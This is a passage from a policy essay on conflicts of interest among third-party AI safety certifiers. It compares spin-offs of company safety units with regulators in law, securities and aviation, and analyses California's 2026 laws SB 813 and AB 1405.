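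AEF-1, a standard published by a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. The standard is useful for embedded evaluators, whose main conflict of interest is with the company they are visiting. A unit that has left Company A to certify Company B must also be independent of Company A.

### Ties that survive a spin-off

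If Company A made its unit a separate organisation, several ties between them could remain. Most have a fairly simple remedy, but some remedies are expensive.

| Surviving tie | How it could affect a decision on Company B | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Company A owns shares in the certifier | Company A can replace directors or press for a sale | Company A gives up its votes immediately and sells all its shares by a fixed date |
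| The certifier or its staff own shares in Company A | They gain if Company B's launch is late | Company A funds the spin-off in cash, and staff sell their shares before working on cases |
| Company A supplies free computing power | Company A can withdraw it after an unwelcome decision | The certifier buys computing from several suppliers or uses a public facility |
| Company A gives early access to its models | The certifier may avoid upsetting Company A | The law or licence requires every developer to give equivalent access |
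| Company A is the largest client | Losing Company A could bankrupt the certifier | A limit on income from one client, or payment from a central fund |
| Staff expect to return to Company A | They protect their future careers | Company A promises no jobs and agrees not to rehire them for two years |
| The certifier keeps using Company A's tests | The tests may suit Company A's models | Outside experts check the tests on several developers' models |

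A small, non-voting stake in the certifier might give Company A little influence. But if the certifier held shares in Company A, it would have a direct interest in harming Company B. Suppose Company A endowed its former unit with $50 million of Company A shares, and a delay to Company B's model raised their value by 1 per cent. The certifier would gain $500,000, as much as the fee for an examination in the earlier example. An endowment of $50 million in cash would not create this interest.

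In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball expects private regulators to need staff from frontier AI companies, some of whom will have a financial interest in their old employers. He suggests requiring them to sell those interests, keeping people with recent industry experience off the regulators' boards, and setting a legal limit on the share of staff who have worked in the industry. The government's routine audits could check compliance.

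These are sensible proposals, but Ball doesn't say how recent is too recent or how high the limit should be. A certifier could also easily meet a limit for the whole organisation without changing who makes the decisions. Suppose it has 40 employees and at most half may come from AI companies. It could hire 20 lawyers and administrators from other industries and still fill all 12 places on Company B's testing team with former employees of Company A.

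The limit should therefore apply to each examination. Former employees of Company A could run tests on Company B's model, but someone with no recent tie to either company should decide whether the model passes. This would need fewer outsiders than a strict limit on the whole staff, and they would make the decisions that matter most.

Selling shares can also take time, because many AI companies are privately held and restrict sales by employees. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, would not remove the conflict of interest while it still held shares the employee knew about. Until employees can sell, they should stay off cases involving Company A or its competitors, which may be most of the certifier's work.

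A limit on income from one client is harder still to apply to frontier AI. EU rules require the auditor of a listed company or bank to raise the matter with the client's audit committee if that client has supplied more than 15 per cent of the auditor's fees for three years in a row. A certifier would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. It could also certify ordinary business software, but its specialists would then spend less time on the most dangerous models. A central fund would avoid this problem because no client would decide whether the certifier got paid.

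### Solicitors and their regulator

The Law Society of England and Wales used to both represent and regulate solicitors. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, the British competition authority, reviewed the legal professions and found that several of their rules harmed competition. It complained, in a passage that Clark and Hadfield quote, that the professions were "run by producers largely on behalf of producers". The professions did not change the rules, and a second review in 2004 recommended a new system.

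The Legal Services Act 2007 created a supervisory board that oversees the bodies regulating lawyers. The Law Society, which both represented and regulated solicitors, had to separate the two roles, and it placed regulation in the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Clark and Hadfield describe the SRA as an approved regulator, but formally the Law Society kept that status and delegated the work to the SRA. The SRA became a separate company only in 2021, and the Law Society still owned it.

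The wider reforms had some success. Clark and Hadfield report that new kinds of legal business gained about a third of the market within three to six years, and that these businesses innovated more and had more satisfied customers. Separation gave the old regulators new boards and rules about independence, but they mostly continued to regulate as they had before.

The regulators also faced little competition, because each was responsible for people with a particular professional title, such as solicitor or barrister. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator might therefore have to retrain. Businesses licensed under the new system could switch more easily, but they could enter the market only from 2012 and, according to Clark and Hadfield, had several licensing bodies to choose from only after 2017.

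In the same way, staff at Company A's former unit might still regard Company A's safeguards as normal and ask Company B to explain every departure from them, even after selling all their shares. Company B could also find it hard to leave the unit if it had built its safety documents and testing software around the unit's requirements. Clark and Hadfield suggest that regulators should have to transfer their test sets and results when a client switches. This would make switching easier, although the old certifier should redact anything that reveals another client's secrets.

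### NASD, Nasdaq and FINRA

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) regulated American stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, which it had opened in 1971. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that although Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar, dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which made trading more expensive for investors.

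The SEC, the American securities regulator, concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. It also moved its regulatory work into a subsidiary, NASD Regulation.

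For several years, the regulator and the market still had the same parent. NASD began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and sold its last shares in 2006. In 2007, NASD combined with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

In this case the regulator kept the old organisation and sold the business, the reverse of a spin-off from Company A. The sale left the regulator with a large investment fund, so it had income that did not come from the companies it regulated. A cash endowment could give a former safety unit the same kind of income.

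FINRA now sells regulatory services to stock exchanges, including some that compete with each other. In 2010, it took over monitoring of trading on the New York Stock Exchange's markets. An organisation that works for several exchanges can spot a trader who spreads a manipulative scheme across them. Similarly, a certifier that tests several developers' models could notice that the same attack works on all of them.

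FINRA's separation from Nasdaq ended a conflict of ownership but left one that comes from selling services, because the exchanges are still its clients. They remain legally responsible for regulating their own markets and can take the work back, as the New York Stock Exchange did with much of its monitoring in 2016. An exchange may have good reasons for doing this, such as having better technology of its own, but a regulator that expects to lose a contract has a reason to please the client.

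### Would a spin-off escape the conflict?

Clark and Hadfield argue that a safety firm spun out of an aircraft manufacturer would escape the conflict created by managers' orders. They imagine that the US aviation regulator would oversee the firm and give it the clear objective of guaranteeing that new aircraft were safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly them within a day of study. The firm, they argue, would face strong economic pressure to find good ways of checking both.

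They are right that Boeing could not give the new firm's engineers orders. A Boeing manager could not dismiss them or move them to another project, and an engineer who found a fault could report it without bypassing her own employer. The firm would also have a licence to protect.

The manufacturer could still end the contract. Suppose it supplies $80 million of the firm's $100 million annual income. If it leaves, the firm will probably have to dismiss most of its engineers. The engineers know this, so they may feel pressure to please the manufacturer even if nobody orders them to. Some of them may also have designed the systems they are now checking. A clear objective helps only if the regulator can find out, before an aircraft crashes, that the firm has missed it.

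A spin-off would do more to remove the conflict between Company A and Company B. Company A's unit has a reason to be harsh on Company B because Company A profits when Company B is late. That reason mostly disappears once Company A has no shares in the unit, and the unit and its staff have no shares in Company A. Old loyalties may last for a few years, but they are weaker than a continuing financial interest and easier to manage by choosing who works on each case. Clark and Hadfield's claim is about a firm that certifies its former parent, where a spin-off helps least. The claim would be stronger for a firm that certifies its former parent's competitors.

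The new certifier should begin with those competitors and leave Company A to another certifier for perhaps three years. By then, many of the new certifier's original staff will have moved on, and Company A will have replaced most of the safeguards they designed. This rule would also stop Company A from becoming the dominant client at the start, when the new certifier most needs money. The new certifier would need a cash endowment or public funding instead.

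Company A might still refuse to spin off the unit, because it needs people to test its own models. If the 20 most experienced of its 60 safety researchers left, its next model might get weaker testing before any outsider saw it. A government that encourages spin-offs should therefore also pay to train new testers. Otherwise, a spin-off might improve scrutiny of Company B's models by weakening scrutiny of Company A's.

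## Government licensing and supervision of certifiers

Even after a spin-off, Company B has to trust promises it cannot check. It cannot read a competitor's emails, interview the unit's testers or find out whether a former employee of Company A still expects a job there. It could sue, but Hydrolevel had already lost its business by the time it won its case. Private accreditors do inspect certifiers, but the certifiers usually pay them, so the accreditors also have a conflict of interest. A government can demand documents, take confidential complaints and stop a certifier from operating.

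### The supervisor's tools

A supervisor can test a certifier before licensing it by giving it a problem with a known answer, which reveals more than reading its manuals. In 2010, GAO investigators used four invented companies to apply for Energy Star labels, the US government's mark for energy-efficient products, for 20 products that did not exist. They got 15 approved, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. A supervisor of AI certifiers could similarly weaken a model's safeguards on purpose, give the model to a certifier, and see whether the certifier notices.

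Once a certifier is licensed, the supervisor can retest products the certifier has passed. After a Government Accountability Office investigation, the Environmental Protection Agency required outside certification for Energy Star products, and certifiers must now retest at least 10 per cent of the models each year. Repeat tests mainly catch lenient certifiers, because they cover only products that passed.

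To catch a unit that is too harsh on rivals, the supervisor could have Company B submit a decoy, a model the supervisor already knows to be sound, without telling Company A's unit that it is a test. Suppose an honest unit wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound models, while a biased one fails 40 per cent of those from rivals. If the supervisor uses ten decoys and investigates any unit that fails three or more, it will catch the biased unit about 83 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect the honest one about 7 per cent of the time. Ten full examinations would take too long, so the decoys would have to cover short, standard tests. Even so, this is one of the few ways to measure harshness, which otherwise leaves little evidence.

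The supervisor should also inspect the certifier itself. Its inspectors can check who opened Company B's files, compare wait times for rivals and other clients, and ask testers privately whether anyone has pressured them. Testers also need a way to contact the supervisor between inspections, because a manager can behave well just during an inspection.

The supervisor can suspend a certifier's work for a time or revoke its licence. As a milder step, it can fine the certifier, bar it from one kind of test or put a monitor in its office.

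### Can a government afford to revoke a licence?

If there are only three certifiers, revoking one's license may hurt developers more than the certifier. Suppose each certifier examines ten models a year and could manage twelve. If the supervisor revokes one license, the other two certifiers can take on four of the ten models, leaving six without a certifier. The government must then keep those six off the market or waive the requirement. A certifier that foresees this has little reason to fear revocation.

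If one of *n* equal certifiers is lost, each of the others needs spare capacity equal to 1/(*n* − 1) of its normal work to take over the lost certifier's share. That is 50 per cent with three certifiers, 25 per cent with five and 10 per cent with eleven. With three certifiers, a third of each one's specialists would normally be idle. No certifier will pay for that itself, so a government that wants a credible threat would have to pay for some of the spare capacity or employ its own testers.

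The market for large audits has already had this problem. American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen in 2002 over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm collapsed, leaving four large accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had helped rich clients evade tax, prosecutors accepted $456 million and an outside monitor instead of putting the firm on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors did not want to reduce four firms to three.

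AI has even fewer certifiers. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports strict oversight but concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. Threats of smaller penalties are therefore more credible. A supervisor could ban Company A's unit from examining competitors for a year while letting it test software for hospitals, or transfer one kind of test to a government laboratory.

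### How the FAA supervised Boeing's unit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long relied on manufacturers' engineers because it lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft. It used to appoint individual engineers inside these companies to act on its behalf. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises the company instead and lets it choose and manage the members of its own certification unit. Boeing's unit came under this system in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 members, while the FAA office supervising it had just over 40 staff.

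The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, gave several warnings before the 737 MAX crashes:

- In 2011, he reported that the FAA had greatly reduced its own role in approving the people who did this work, leaving the choice to the companies.
- In 2012, he found that managers in the FAA office responsible for large aircraft had not always supported employees who tried to hold Boeing accountable.
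- In 2015, he reported that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many supervisors it needed, and did not aim its checks at the greatest risks. One manufacturer was approving about 90 per cent of the design decisions on its own aircraft.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased the maximum angle MCAS could move the horizontal tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general reported in 2021 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change, although some of the agency's flight-test staff did.

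Members of Boeing's unit also felt pressure from their employer. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, later obtained by a committee of the US House of Representatives, 39 per cent of the unit members who replied perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had these figures two years before the first crash. A supervisor would get an early warning at little expense by running such a survey itself and keeping the answers from the company.

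The FAA was short of staff, but it also had fewer chances to learn how the new systems worked as Boeing's engineers did more of the technical work. That gave it more reason to delegate. A government that relied on AI companies' safety units could end up in the same position within a few generations of models.

### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual members of units like Boeing's and assign them safety advisers from its own staff. The Act forbids companies from interfering with unit members and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical new design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will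 react.

The last of these rules would transfer well to AI. A government could let an outside certifier run most of the tests but do the first examination of any new type of safeguard itself. Government staff would then have to understand the safeguard before relying on a certifier's opinion of it.

The Act also set up an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit by then, and the panel found that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere but could still retaliate against unit members through pay and the order of temporary layoffs. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently, and that some employees doubted the reporting systems would protect them.

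So three years after Congress banned interference, a Boeing engineer could still reasonably wonder whether a difficult decision would cost her money. A supervisor of Company A's unit should see pay, promotion and redundancy decisions for every tester as well as for the head of the unit. If testers who pass Company B's models get smaller rises than those who find fault with them, the supervisor can then act without proving that a manager ordered testers to find fault.

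The FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. It left Boeing's authorisation in place, but in 2022 renewed it for three years instead of five. In 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates. The FAA could take back this work because its own inspectors were able to do it. A government could not do the same with an AI certifier unless it had its own AI testers.

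### California's two laws

California has started to build a supervision system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, contrary to some commentary that SB 813 failed.

SB 813 covers IVOs, the private bodies that the state will designate to assess AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designation. It has to consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant:

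- can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable methods for doing so;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates.

An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider misleading applications and reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding and governance.

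AB 1405 covers a wider group, everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the independence rules:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest.
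- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may work on an audit of a company where, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards. The agency may add further standards for the other auditors.

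The employment rule is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor could apply for a job with the client days after signing her report, and she might well soften the report with that in mind. The rule on auditing one's own work also fits awkwardly with the requirement that the report describe, where appropriate, measures to fix each fault. If Company B adopts the measures, the same auditor may be judging her own advice a year later, although suggesting a safeguard is probably not the same as materially designing it.

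The state registers auditors without first vetting them. An auditor supplies its name, qualifications, procedures and a description of its services, and the state publishes these with a statement that it does not endorse the auditor. The agency may investigate complaints from the public. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the violation, remove the auditor from the registry. Auditors may not punish employees who report violations. But if the registered auditor is a subsidiary of Company A, this protection covers the subsidiary's staff and not an employee elsewhere in Company A who sees a manager pressing the subsidiary for a delay.

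Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and its audit carries limited weight in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if a state-designated body had certified its model. A person suing would have had to prove otherwise. Dropping this presumption was sensible while developers choose their own verifiers, because a developer has more to gain from finding a lenient verifier when a certificate gives it more protection.

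### Would Company A's unit qualify?

Neither law explicitly mentions competitors, so the answer depends on how the agency interprets several general clauses. The table shows the likely result if the client is Company B.

| Clause | Unit inside Company A | Subsidiary of Company A | Spin-off with no remaining ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, no interest likely to impair objectivity | Fails. Company A profits if Company B is late. | Fails, because its owner profits. | Passes. |
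| AB 1405, no review of own work | Passes, unless it built or ran Company B's safeguards. | Same. | Same. |
| AB 1405, 12-month rule | Passes. The rule excludes only recent Company B staff. | Same. | Same. |
| SB 813, no dependence on the assessed company | Passes. Company B has no control over Company A. | Passes. | Passes, if it could survive without Company B. |
| SB 813, managing conflicts of interest | Doubtful. The agency could reject a firewall or accept one. | Doubtful, for the same reason. | Passes. |
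| SB 813, fee not tied to the result | Passes with an ordinary fee. | Passes. | Passes. |

A unit inside Company A could not register separately because it is not a legal person. Company A would have to register as the auditor, which would make the conflict of interest obvious.

Only the general clause in AB 1405 excludes Company A. Its lawyers could argue that a strong firewall means nobody should reasonably expect bias. Research on bias and American procurement officials' treatment of impaired objectivity both weaken that argument, but the agency or a court would have to decide. SB 813 would be much easier to satisfy because its independence clause only requires independence from the company being assessed. Company A is wholly independent of Company B, even though it would benefit if Company B failed.

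This difference matters because of the timetable. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the agency's deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the deadline for key work on the auditor registry also moved, from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. But according to Mondaq, auditing without registration becomes illegal only on 1 January 2029. An IVO might therefore hold a state designation for as long as 20 months without having to meet AB 1405's stricter test. The agency could close this gap by requiring in the IVO criteria that an applicant be independent of the client's competitors.

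A firm spun off from Company A would qualify to certify Company B if it had cut its ties to Company A. Former employees who were responsible for Company A's safeguards could not help certify Company A for 12 months. It is less clear whether the firm itself could review those safeguards, because its staff designed them before the firm existed. The agency should treat the safeguards as the firm's own work. Otherwise, Company A could register a new company and have its former staff's review of their own work count as an independent audit.

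The 12-month rule also doesn't cover the people most likely to favour Company A when the client is Company B. A tester could leave Company A in June and examine Company B's model in July. Only the general clause on interests and relationships would apply, and someone would have to argue that recent employment by a rival fell under that clause.

SB 813's test of dependence may disqualify some independent evaluators. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR took no fee, but it could hardly have analysed so much material without the credits. If the agency counts this as operational dependence, it will exclude some of the most capable evaluators. It would do better to require developers to provide credits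 to any licensed evaluator on published terms, so that no developer could withdraw them after a critical report.

SB 813 also requires the agency to set up working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers bring useful knowledge and can watch one another, but they will also help write the rules for the verifiers that assess their own employers, and could favor those employers. The agency should publish who proposed each requirement and leave the final wording to people who don't work for a developer.

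### California's plan for compulsory verification

Newsom's order also had officials and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, study stronger measures. Their report, published in November, recommends binding state standards and mandatory independent testing throughout the development of powerful models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

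IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies hire their own. This would address the "soft pressure" on evaluators to stay on good terms with the laboratories, which Rif Saurous of METR described at a California Senate hearing.

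The licensed organisations would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then see whether a published report had omitted something serious and compare how the same certifier treated different developers.

Company B could then not refuse verification or the verifier the state sent, so the new rules should exclude Company A's unit. The legislature, which returned to work on 7 December, would have to write these rules. Wiblin warns that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

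Supervision also costs money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 20 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a non-profit with a dozen testers might not. High fees would reduce the number of certifiers and make revocation even less credible. The state should charge developers most of the cost, which is small compared with what they spend on a frontier model.

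### The White House accord and other American measures

In late September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of a White House statement, says the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would therefore have to hire the auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards it might be expected to audit.

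The statement, as Sputnik quotes it, doesn't define an external auditor, so its wording alone would not stop one signatory from hiring another's safety unit. Under AB 1405, this would probably be illegal from 2029 if the work counted as an audit of compliance with California law.

OpenAI's first steps suggest how companies may interpret the promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the work of its four outside assessors to the accord. No competing developer owns any of them, so OpenAI avoided the conflict that Company A's unit would have. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees.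 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A licensing body could set those standards, and assessors could then appeal to someone other than the company they are assessing.

Other proposals would give supervision to a new body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards organisation that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The discussions followed a suggestion by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for something like FINRA. The three companies would have an interest in each other's results and a shared interest in keeping out newcomers, so the organisation would need a board they did not control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes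 a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies now either test themselves or choose their outside evaluators.

The difference between SB 813 and AB 1405 is also worth checking for in Connecticut's IVO pilot, Illinois SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER bill, which OpenAI backs. A clause that requires independence only from the developer being assessed allows that developer's competitors to be assessors. A clause that covers any interest that could bias the assessor probably excludes competitors, and one that names competitors, as the EU's AI Act does, excludes them explicitly.

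### Fragmented standards

Industry groups often object that every state will define a proper audit differently. Company B might have to pay for several audits of the same model, each with its own paperwork, which would burden a small developer more than a large one. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. The objection is stronger because red teams are scarce, and a team that spends a month repeating another state's test can't spend that month looking for new dangers.

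SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing auditing standards and to accept reports that companies obtained for similar purposes, provided the reports meet California's requirements. Without that proviso, Company A and Company B could examine each other under the loose terms of the White House accord and then submit the reports in California. The agency should therefore check who wrote a report before considering its findings.

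The law may also lead to different standards within California, because each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version would have had a state commission publish both minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The November recommendations would bring back a common baseline.

States could agree on who may examine a model, what a report must disclose and when a certifier loses its licence, but let certifiers choose their own attacks. Red teaming works better when certifiers use different tests, because a developer can train its model to pass a single official test. American states could all accept a single audit report, as medical device regulators in five countries do. But unless the states first agreed to bar certifiers from examining their competitors, the most permissive state would decide which certifiers could work in all of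 them.
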